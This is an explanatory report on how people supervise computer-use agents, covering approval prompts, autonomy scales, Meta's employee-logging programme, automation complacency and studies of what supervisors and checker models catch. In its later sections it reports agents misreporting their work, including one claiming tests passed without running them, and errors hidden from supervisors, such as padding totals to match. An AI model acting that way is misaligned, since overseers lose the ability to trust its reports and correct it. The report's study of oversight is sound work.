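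This suggests that an office agent's developers don't have to rely on what a supervisor notices at the time. If the finance department rejects an expense report two weeks later, a specialist can go back through the recorded steps to find out what was wrong with it. The comparison with cars is limited, though, because the fact a specialist needs may not have been recorded. Cameras capture a car's position from several angles, but there may be no document showing whether a dinner was with a client, and the employee may be the only person who knows.

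Karpathy also said a fleet of cars to collect data mattered much more than the choice of sensors. By the same reasoning, a company whose agents have millions of users would have an advantage over a university group with 600 annotators, if it were allowed to use its users' data.

Public evidence that any computer-use agent learns from its users' corrections is hard to find. The open projects describe their training data in detail, and it consists mainly of demonstrations, videos and automatic practice runs. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of the most capable agents keep their training data and methods secret, so some may already be using corrections. There are good theoretical reasons to expect supervision to improve these agents, but there is little direct evidence so far that it does.

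### Corrections and approvals as labels

Even if developers had permission to use everything a supervisor does, they would have trouble interpreting it. Her corrections reveal only the errors she noticed. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and she corrects 60. If the developer treats every step she left alone as correct, the other 40 enter the training data as examples to follow. Training will then teach the agent to avoid obvious mistakes while reinforcing the ones people overlook. Its work could look more reliable to the supervisor even if hidden errors were becoming more common.

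Approvals have a similar weakness. If 95% of an agent's actions are right and the supervisor approves all of them by habit, then 95% of the approved actions are right, and her approvals have added no information. If she checks carefully and catches 80% of the mistakes, the share rises to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 0.99

The developer sees a click on "Approve" in both cases. To distinguish them, it could plant a few known errors and see whether the supervisor catches them, or have a second person review a sample.

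Takeovers are probably the most useful of these signals because they show that something went wrong and include the right actions. But people also take over for other reasons, such as impatience or a need to type a password. A developer that counted every takeover as a failure would train the agent to avoid correct steps.

### Recording employees at work

All of these methods need records of what people do at their computers, and employers have access to many. In April 2026, Meta told its US staff about a tool called the Model Capability Initiative. According to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, the tool captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a list of work programs and websites. In a memo, Meta said its models had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard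 shortcuts, and that employees could help by doing their jobs. Meta said it would not use the data to judge anyone's performance.

The day before, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had said the larger aim was for agents to do most of the work while employees "direct, review and help them improve". This is close to Karpathy's thesis, but it also makes supervision a source of training. The tool, however, recorded employees' ordinary work, so it collected demonstrations rather than corrections.

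Meta employees could not opt out of the logging at first. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* reports that the company was also preparing to lay off around 10% of its workforce, and that some employees feared they were training their replacements. They also worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Jacobs's *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history* describes internal documents showing that the tool covered more than 200 programs and websites. It also captured emails and messages that colleagues abroad had sent to staff in the United States. Meta replied that it had told those colleagues, and that the tool was meant to study how people use software, not what they write.

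That distinction is hard to maintain. An agent can learn to open a dropdown menu without anyone's emails, but it can't learn which option to choose unless it knows what the task is about. The data that would teach an agent the most about office work is also the most likely to be private. One employee argued in an internal analysis that Meta was really building an AI that would know what to select and what to do next. A Meta spokesman called the employees' claims about the tool "fundamentally inaccurate".

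The programme might not have been legal in Europe. Artvoice reports that German courts allow an employer to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the employer suspects a serious crime. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought such recording would probably violate the European Union's data protection law.

By early June more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the tool, and Meta began to let employees pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Bosworth had assured a security engineer that the data was "tightly controlled", according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, but later in June an engineer discovered that people throughout the company could see it, including private conversations. Meta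 switched the tool off within hours, and Washenko (2026) reported the pause on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*.

Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, reported in mid-September that Meta had suspended the programme without cancelling it, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Signatures had passed 1,800 by then. It is unclear what Meta gained. According to NDTV, a manager said in July that the company had not used the data to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff the same month that the data had been more useful than expected. Both statements may be true if Meta had only experimented with the data, but the company has not explained.

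The videos and replica environments have produced measurable gains without recordings of people doing real work, so Artvoice's claim that there is no substitute for such recordings is too strong. The claim is more convincing for private systems and local rules, which appear in neither the videos nor the replicas. AgentNet shows that developers can at least collect recordings with more care. Its annotators signed a consent form that told them not to record private information, and they could review a recording before deciding whether to upload it. Staff members and a language model then checked the tasks, and the project rejected any that contained private information.

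Asking for consent also changes whose work is in the data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leaves out everyone who understood the risks and declined. In an office, the people most likely to decline may be those who handle salaries, medical leave or legal disputes. An agent trained only on volunteers would then have the least experience of the work where its mistakes could do the most harm.

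## What does the human supervisor do?

A supervisor's immediate job is to stop the agent's mistakes before they do damage, though her corrections may one day also help train better agents. Her chances of stopping a mistake in time depend on when she can check the agent's work. Under the closest supervision she approves every action, and under the loosest she sees only the finished work.

### Asking for permission

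At an approval prompt, the agent proposes an action and waits for an answer. If every action needs approval, the supervisor can in principle prevent any mistake. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to work roughly this way by default, with a prompt for every typed command and file change. The drawback, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, is that users can't start a large task and walk away.

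Suppose the agent asks the employee to approve each action as it files her expense report. It needs about thirty actions, so she answers thirty prompts. At five seconds each, they take two and a half minutes, on top of the wait while the agent chooses each action. She could probably have filled in the form herself in that time. The prompts are also hard to judge one at a time. A request to type "23,40" into the Amount box looks fine, but she can't tell whether the amount is right without the taxi receipt in front of her.

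*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the confirmation prompt with a countdown. Its browser extension highlights the button the agent is about to press, explains why, and presses it within five seconds unless the user objects. The user no longer has to click but must keep watching, because the agent continues even if they look away.

In a looser arrangement, the agent asks for approval only before consequential actions, so it needs a way to recognize them. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose developers label each type of action in advance. The agent scrolls without asking, because scrolling never does lasting harm, but it always asks before uploading a file, which counts as irreversible. A click could be either, so a second language model decides whether each click needs the user's approval.

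With this filter, the employee might get two or three prompts instead of thirty, when the agent attaches her receipts and when it is about to press "Submit". At the last prompt, she sees the completed form and can still stop the submission. But she hasn't followed the earlier steps, so a dinner filed under "Travel, local" goes through unless she notices it on the final page. The filter can also be wrong. If a button marked "Save" sends the report to her manager, the second model may let the agent click it without asking her.

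People disagree about which actions an agent should ask about first. Mozannar and colleagues had 12 people each use the prototype for an hour while it simultaneously ordered a pizza, collected recipes and compared aquarium ticket prices. Half thought it didn't need to ask before adding something to a shopping basket. Two wanted it to ask more often than strictly necessary, and four specifically wanted to approve payments.

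GitHub's Copilot assistant asks for permission before it controls an application, and users can keep a list of applications that it may always control. This limits which applications the agent controls, but not what it does in them. An employee who always allows her browser may have given the agent access to the expense system, her email and her bank.

### Watching, stepping in and answering questions

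A supervisor who watches the agent live sees the same screen it does and can stop it at any time. But she may not react in time to prevent a mistake, because the agent doesn't wait for her before it clicks. Watching also takes all of her attention for as long as the task runs. One participant in the Microsoft study objected that watching throughout "defeats the whole purpose". Checking the running time takes less attention and can indicate a problem. On a set of browsing tasks, the prototype's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful ones 237, so a supervisor has reason to check an agent that has been running for much longer than usual.

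Operator required users to take over to enter passwords and payment details, which keeps this information from the agent and lets users see the amount before they pay. This takes seconds, but the agent may have to wait for the user, for example if the expense system requires a login while the employee is in a meeting. Two of the 12 participants would have liked the agent to know their passwords, while two others wanted full control over sensitive information.

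The supervisor can also step in to correct the agent. In Magentic-UI, the agent's browser appears inside the user's window, and the agent gives up control as soon as the user starts using that browser. Study participants corrected the agent when it searched on the wrong kind of website and when it wrongly assumed where they lived. Several noticed an error only after the agent had moved on, and asked for a way to change an earlier step and continue from there.

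Sometimes the agent starts the exchange, for example by asking whether a dinner was with a client. The supervisor can answer a short question like this quickly, but such questions don't prevent errors that the agent makes confidently. Too many questions would also defeat the purpose of automating the work, so Mozannar and colleagues instruct their agents to try everything else before asking. They found no objective signal for the right moment to interrupt and settled on this instruction by trying out the system. Two participants preferred to get several questions at once rather than one at a time.

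Deferral goes further, because the agent passes a whole case to a person. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy imagined AIs handling 80% of a call centre's volume and delegating the other 20% to people. If a finance department worked this way with a hundred expense reports, its staff would see twenty. They could prevent any harm in those twenty, but they would have to do the work themselves, and the twenty would probably be harder than average. Unless someone checked a sample of the other eighty, nobody would see them, and if the agent got 5% of them wrong, four faulty reports would go through.

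### Reviewing finished work

In the loosest arrangement, the agent doesn't involve the employee until the expense report is done. If the agent stops at a saved draft, she can correct every amount before the finance department sees it, but if it submits the claim, she has to withdraw it, and the money may already have been paid. Correcting a draft also doesn't undo what the agent did along the way, such as emailing a client to ask for a missing receipt.

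Review takes one block of time instead of many interruptions. Reviewing thirty lines and thirty receipts may take a long time, and some people do it more carefully than others. One participant in the Microsoft study went through the code and all the screenshots, while another glanced at the results. A third received five of the six recipes that matched the request and considered that good enough. A fourth saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site, said this rather defeated the point, and trusted the answer anyway. This may be an early sign of automation complacency, people's tendency to check less when a machine is usually right.

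### Levels of autonomy

Engineers classified such arrangements long before language models existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT described ten levels of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version Sheridan published with two colleagues in 2000 and adds the closest arrangement for an office agent.

| Level | What the computer does | Closest arrangement |
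|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, so the person decides and acts | Takeover |
| 2–4 | Lists the options, narrows them down, or recommends one | The agent asks which option to choose |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approval prompts |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts | A five-second countdown, or watching live |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Review of finished work |
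| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | A log that the supervisor opens when something looks wrong |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Deferral, since the agent chooses which cases people see |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | None of those described here |

A product can work at several levels during one task. An agent filing an expense report may read the receipts at level 7, ask for approval to submit at level 5, and leave the password to the employee at level 1. Sheridan and his colleagues allowed for this in 2000 by separately rating information gathering, analysis, decision and action.

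Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, propose six levels for agents that use screens, inspired by those for self-driving cars. At level 0 the person does everything. At level 1 the software makes suggestions, such as pointing out a missing attachment, and at level 2 it carries out single commands. At level 3 it can complete a familiar task with many steps, such as setting a recurring alarm, but stops for confirmation when something unexpected happens. At level 4 it works across several programs and needs help only in rare cases, such as a login. At level 5 it could handle a new employee's entire onboarding. Feng and Chen place most agents in practical use between levels 1 and 3, and consider the newer ones based on language models a step towards level 4.

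An agent that finds receipts in an inbox, enters them in a web form and asks only for the password is at level 4 of this scheme. But the scheme combines what an agent can do with how closely someone supervises it. If an employer required approval for every click, the same agent would be at level 5 of the older scale, though no less capable. The older scale is more useful to a supervisor because it specifies who makes a decision and when the supervisor finds out about it.

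### What the supervisor can see

Supervision is easier when the agent works in software the supervisor already knows. An employee who has filed dozens of expense reports will notice at once that the agent has selected "Meals" for a taxi fare. If the agent used an API, the same mistake might appear in a log as the wrong four-digit code.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, argue for designing screens that suit both people and agents. People should still be able to follow the work and intervene, while agents need clear labels, stable layouts and messages that don't vanish between screenshots. They built pairs of interfaces with the same functions and found that agents completed more tasks on the redesigned versions, by up to 46 percentage points, while people found these versions no harder to use. The redesign could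 plausibly improve supervision too, but these results only cover usability.

A familiar screen helps the supervisor much less when reviewing a task after the agent has finished it. Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps per office task. At three seconds per screenshot, reviewing one such task would take about 16 minutes, and reviewing ten would take more than two and a half hours. Because each screenshot shows the screen at only one moment, a supervisor could look at all 318 and still not notice that the agent never attached a receipt.

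When an agent works in code, there may be nothing on the screen to watch. Someone watching the browser while GPT-5.5 booked its hotel suite would not have seen a form being filled in. Working mainly in code can also be much cheaper, so the most economical way to run an agent may be the hardest for an office worker to follow.

Code leaves a written record, and programmers have good tools for reading it. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that a programmer can see an agent's work as a "diff", a display of which lines it added, changed or removed. If the agent edits three lines of a 10,000-line program, the reviewer can concentrate on those three. Slides have nothing comparable, because they consist of graphics arranged in space, and somebody would have to build a tool to show what had moved. Expense reports often have the same problem, because when the agent edits an existing report, the form shows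 only the current values and the employee has to remember the earlier ones.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that lets the supervisor check the results instead of following the steps. Its display is similar to a diff for ordinary programs, showing what each item should become, what must stay the same, and what the program currently displays. For an expense report, it could show that the new taxi fare should appear as €23.40 and that last month's approved claim must not change. A separate instance of the model checks fresh screenshots before the system marks the task finished. The agent must also make every change through real clicks and keystrokes, so it can't work out of sight.

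This control slows the work. In an automated test, TaskVM took 2.2 times as long as an agent using the same model directly. It met all the conditions in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for the other agent, a difference too small to mean much. TaskVM stood out more in undoing mistakes. It classifies actions as reversible, such as clearing a draft; compensatable, such as sending a message that can be followed by a correction; or irreversible, such as completing a payment. When a task required restoring an earlier state, TaskVM succeeded in four of six trials, while the two ordinary agents failed in all eight of theirs.

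Yang, Pu and their co-authors also had 37 people use both TaskVM and a chat interface. Both used recorded runs, so the agent performed equally well in each. Participants felt better able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM and trusted it more. These were impressions, and greater trust is an improvement only if people also catch the errors.

### How people supervise in practice

The largest body of evidence on what supervisors do comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from companies that use Claude through its API. Claude classified the interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

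People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.

Anthropic interprets this as people no longer approving each action and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase could arise because people who approve each action can refuse at the prompt and have less need to interrupt. People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting Claude. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares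 hold for experienced users, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

Claude Code also stops on its own, and on difficult work it asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to request passwords or other access (12%) or approval (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

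When companies used agents through Anthropic's API, people appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible. This is reassuring about the average action, but the sample is weak evidence about office work because about half of the actions were in software engineering. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer checks the work later.

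Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people think about plans and click through prompts by habit. But most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Plans also give people more to disagree about, because a safe plan can still be the wrong one. Participants in the Microsoft study often edited plans just to add their own preferences.

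Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the program to stop asking about typed commands. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make agents safe, but he wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's alternative.

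Under that alternative, another AI handles most approvals. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

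### How much help raises completion

Two experiments measured how much a supervisor adds to the agent's success. Mozannar and colleagues used 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires browsing, reading files and sometimes writing code. Another language model played the user. It commented on the agent's plan, answered when the agent asked for help, and gave its own answer if the agent produced none.

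Without a user, the agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly. With a simulated user who had a written solution plan, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. With a user who had a stronger model but no plan, it answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

The agent received more help than these requests show. The simulated user also commented on the plans, and in the first of the two set-ups it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The improvement was about 22 percentage points, so the user's answers could account for much of it. Mozannar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because real people can step in at any time. But real people rarely have a written solution, and they are sometimes unavailable.

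Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot with three of the researchers as its users, on 27 tasks from WebArena, which uses copies of shopping, social and technical websites. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks on its own and 95% with a person's help. People working alone completed 89%. With the agent, the person took an average of 1.1 of the 7.5 steps per task, or 15.2%, compared with 9.9 steps when working alone.

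The lead over people working alone is fewer than two tasks in 27, and the researchers knew their own tool well. Steps are also a poor measure of effort, because the person took one step but had to watch the agent take the other six, with a countdown of up to five seconds for each. At the same rate of 15.2%, people would have to take about 48 steps scattered through a 318-step office task.

A weaker agent, a small version of Meta's Llama model, completed 4% of the tasks on its own and 81% with human help. People working without the agent completed more than that, even though those helping it still took almost half of the steps. An agent has to reach a certain standard before supervising it is better than doing the work.

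### What European law requires

For some uses, the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants and banks use to assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

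The person in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also requires the system's design to help her stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. It doesn't generally require her to approve individual actions, so several of the arrangements above could satisfy it. An arrangement that gave her no usable way to see what the agent is doing probably wouldn't comply, even with a stop button.

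These duties were to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys, from 2 August 2028. An agent that only fills in expense forms will probably not count as high-risk, but one that an employer uses to judge staff by their expense claims might.

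## Do supervisors notice when the agent goes wrong?

All these arrangements depend on the supervisor noticing an error in time to act on it. In recent experiments, people who knew that an agent could be wrong still missed about half of its less obvious errors, and sometimes more. Psychologists had seen pilots and control-room operators struggle to supervise reliable machines long before language models existed.

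### Why attention fades

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on long patrols missed signals. In his best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it took a double step. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more double steps.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied this research to factories and cockpits. It concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens, so the monitoring has to be done by an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Approval prompts have the same weakness, since people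 can approve an action without taking in what it does.

If an agent takes ten seconds per action, an office task of 318 actions lasts 53 minutes. More happens on an agent's screen than on Mackworth's dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But wrong clicks, like the signals on the dial, are rare, and they look much like right ones.

People also stop checking because they trust the machine. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for an employee who answers email while her agent works. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking independently. An employee might overlook a missing receipt because the agent gave no warning, or change a correct category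 because the agent recommended a wrong one. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

Programmers who use agents behave in much the same way. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they tend to step back as their confidence in the agent grows, and only 30.8% of those surveyed review its changes step by step. This can be sensible, because checking a reliable agent finds fewer errors per hour. But it also means that a better agent doesn't reduce undetected errors as much as its error rate suggests. If the agent gets a share e of the reports wrong and the supervisor catches a share d of those, the share of faulty reports that get through is

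e × (1 − d)

Suppose an agent gets 5% of reports wrong and an alert supervisor catches 80% of the faulty ones. Out of 1,000 reports, ten faulty ones get through. If a better agent gets only 2% wrong but the supervisor relaxes and catches 30%, fourteen get through. If the agent gets 1% wrong and the supervisor still catches 30%, seven get through. These rates are invented, but they show that a moderate improvement in the agent can make the final result worse if the supervisor relaxes. Once the agent's error rate is below 1%, fewer than ten faulty reports get through even if the supervisor stops checking.

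The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can compensate for a fault and so hide it until it is beyond control, and she argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". An agent that adds a minibar charge to make an expense report match the hotel invoice does not fail obviously, because the totals agree, the form accepts them, and the supervisor gets no warning.

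### Why people lose the skill to take over

A supervisor who notices an error must also be able to fix it. Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate without use, so even an experienced operator may no longer be skilled after months of watching a machine. Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, and handling that requires more skill than normal work.

Knowledge fades too, because people find it hard to recall what they rarely use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. The same could happen in a finance department. Current staff know why a client dinner needs a guest list because they have processed hundreds of claims, but a new employee who has only approved the agent's claims may not.

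The person taking over also needs to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, an employee who takes over an expense report at step 200 has to find out which receipts the agent has entered, which emails it has read and what it has assumed. Unlike a pilot, she can usually take half an hour to do so.

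### Watching an automated car

The closest everyday comparison is a driver watching a self-driving car. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and described her distraction as typical of automation complacency. It also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

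A controlled study shows that drivers can watch the road and still fail to act when an automated car needs them to. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and his colleagues had 76 people drive a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid, 21 of the drivers (28%) hit it while looking straight at it. They did not realize in time that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

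The comparison with office work holds for attention and expectations. An employee can look at "Meals" beside a taxi fare and let it pass because the agent has been right all week. The comparison holds less well for timing, because a car's operator has seconds to react, while an expense report can stay in draft until the afternoon and the finance department can often reverse a mistaken payment.

An office error can stay hidden for weeks, whereas a driver who misses an obstacle finds out immediately. An accountant may not notice a wrong account code until closing the quarter, if at all. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies reported incidents, describes a case involving Lovable, a service that builds software with AI. Its agent wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went out with the flaw,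 and one exposed 18,697 user records.

Delay also deprives the supervisor of feedback. If she doesn't hear about the wrong account code for three months, she will have approved hundreds more reports by then, trusting the agent as much as before.

### What people catch

The most direct evidence comes from Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, the outcome was wrong despite human supervision in one of nine completed pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six supervisors noticed, and none of those three worked out the right answer.

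In the second study, people returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They used three experimental displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short explanation with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
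| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People also spent longer with the list of requirements. But their comments help explain why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

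The third study combined the best features in a new display and compared it with the ordinary list of steps. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. The small gain apparently came from the correct answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one.

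The new display helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But it also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. One likely reason is that it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the record was wrong. These studies are too small to measure the effect of a display precisely, but they give little reason to hope that a clearer one will solve the problem. The participants were also deliberately looking for errors, and some said they would not make the same effort in everyday life.

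Supervisors often read only the agent's final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions and found that the messages mentioned about 9% of the actions. Summaries normally omit most actions, but baseless claims are a bigger problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files without running them. When an agent had departed from its plan, its message also tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done. The study doesn't establish how common false claims are, because its automatic judge agreed poorly with a human judge.

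Even people who can inspect an agent's work line by line miss many of its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

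Participants with more programming skill did better, as Bainbridge would have expected. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than people who rarely did. Knowing the work seems to help a supervisor more than experience with the tool, which is worrying if using the tool replaces doing the work.

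A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed test, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. Relatedly, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had never encountered a particular kind of failure rated it as less noticeable than people who had.

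Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded their participants' eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably showed who was about to miss a defect. Time spent on the task was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also typed for a smaller share of the time, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some cars use a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. A similar camera could show that a supervisor had left her desk, but probably not that she had stopped thinking about what was on the screen.

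Supervision can narrow what people see, but it can also help them avoid manipulation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others, with the option to stop it. They avoided the manipulation more often when supervising for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. For the ticked box, avoidance rose from 33% when people did the task themselves to 80% when they supervised.

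This is the most encouraging result for supervisors, but it is partly due to Operator, which avoided many of the designs without help. People also stopped tasks whenever the agent did something unexpected, so they could avoid a manipulation without recognizing it. They said they noticed fewer of the designs when supervising than when working alone, because they followed the agent's path and ignored the rest of the page. One participant said that the agent had clicked on an item and that they "did not even see other ones". An employee supervising a hotel booking may check the room the agent chose without noticing the cheaper one beside it.

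### Can another model do the checking?

If people are poor at spotting rare errors, a second model could check the agent's work instead. A model doesn't get bored, so it can check a thousand reports as carefully as one. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) tested how well five models do this. Each model received the instruction and the final screenshot, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and stated its confidence. The study compared these verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' automatic checks.

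| Model | macOS tasks | Windows tasks | Linux tasks (OSWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 68% | 73% |
| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 69% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 82% | 66% | 68% |

These figures are the share of verdicts that were correct. All five models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But some of the difficulty comes from judging from a single screenshot, which can't show whether the agent sent an email twice or changed a setting in another program. Two models given the same screenshot may also make the same mistake.

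Suppose an agent prepares 100 expense reports for a finance department, 20 of them faulty, and a model judges both good and faulty reports correctly 79% of the time. The model would approve about 63 good reports and four faulty ones, so about 6% of the approved reports would be faulty, compared with 20% of the original 100. It would send the other 33 to a person, and about half of those would be faulty. This would be a useful filter, because a person who has a third as many reports to check and finds errors more often is less likely to lose concentration.

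On long tasks, the model may catch far fewer than the assumed 79% of faulty reports. The automatic checker in the StateAct set-up missed about nine in ten imperfect results. At that rate, about 18 of the 20 faulty reports would get through.

CUAAudit does suggest a way to use an imperfect checker, because GPT-4o seems to have been unsure when it was wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan measured this with the Brier score, the average of

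(p − y)²

where p is the model's stated probability that the task is complete, and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On the Linux tasks, GPT-4o was wrong 23% of the time but scored 0.074. If it called a task complete whenever p was above 50%, its wrong verdicts must typically have had a confidence below about 60%. A department could therefore send the uncertain cases to a person. The programmers who missed hidden defects gave no such signal, since most of them were confident. This result needs confirmation on newer models and longer tasks.

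CUAAudit tested only task completion, but an agent can complete a task and still do something unsafe. *OSGuard* (2026) tests checkers that review single actions before the agent performs them. The checker must allow each action, block it as unrelated to the task, or block it as unsafe. For example, if an agent files a correct expense report but also tries to give a stranger access to the receipts, the checker should block the attempt to share them.

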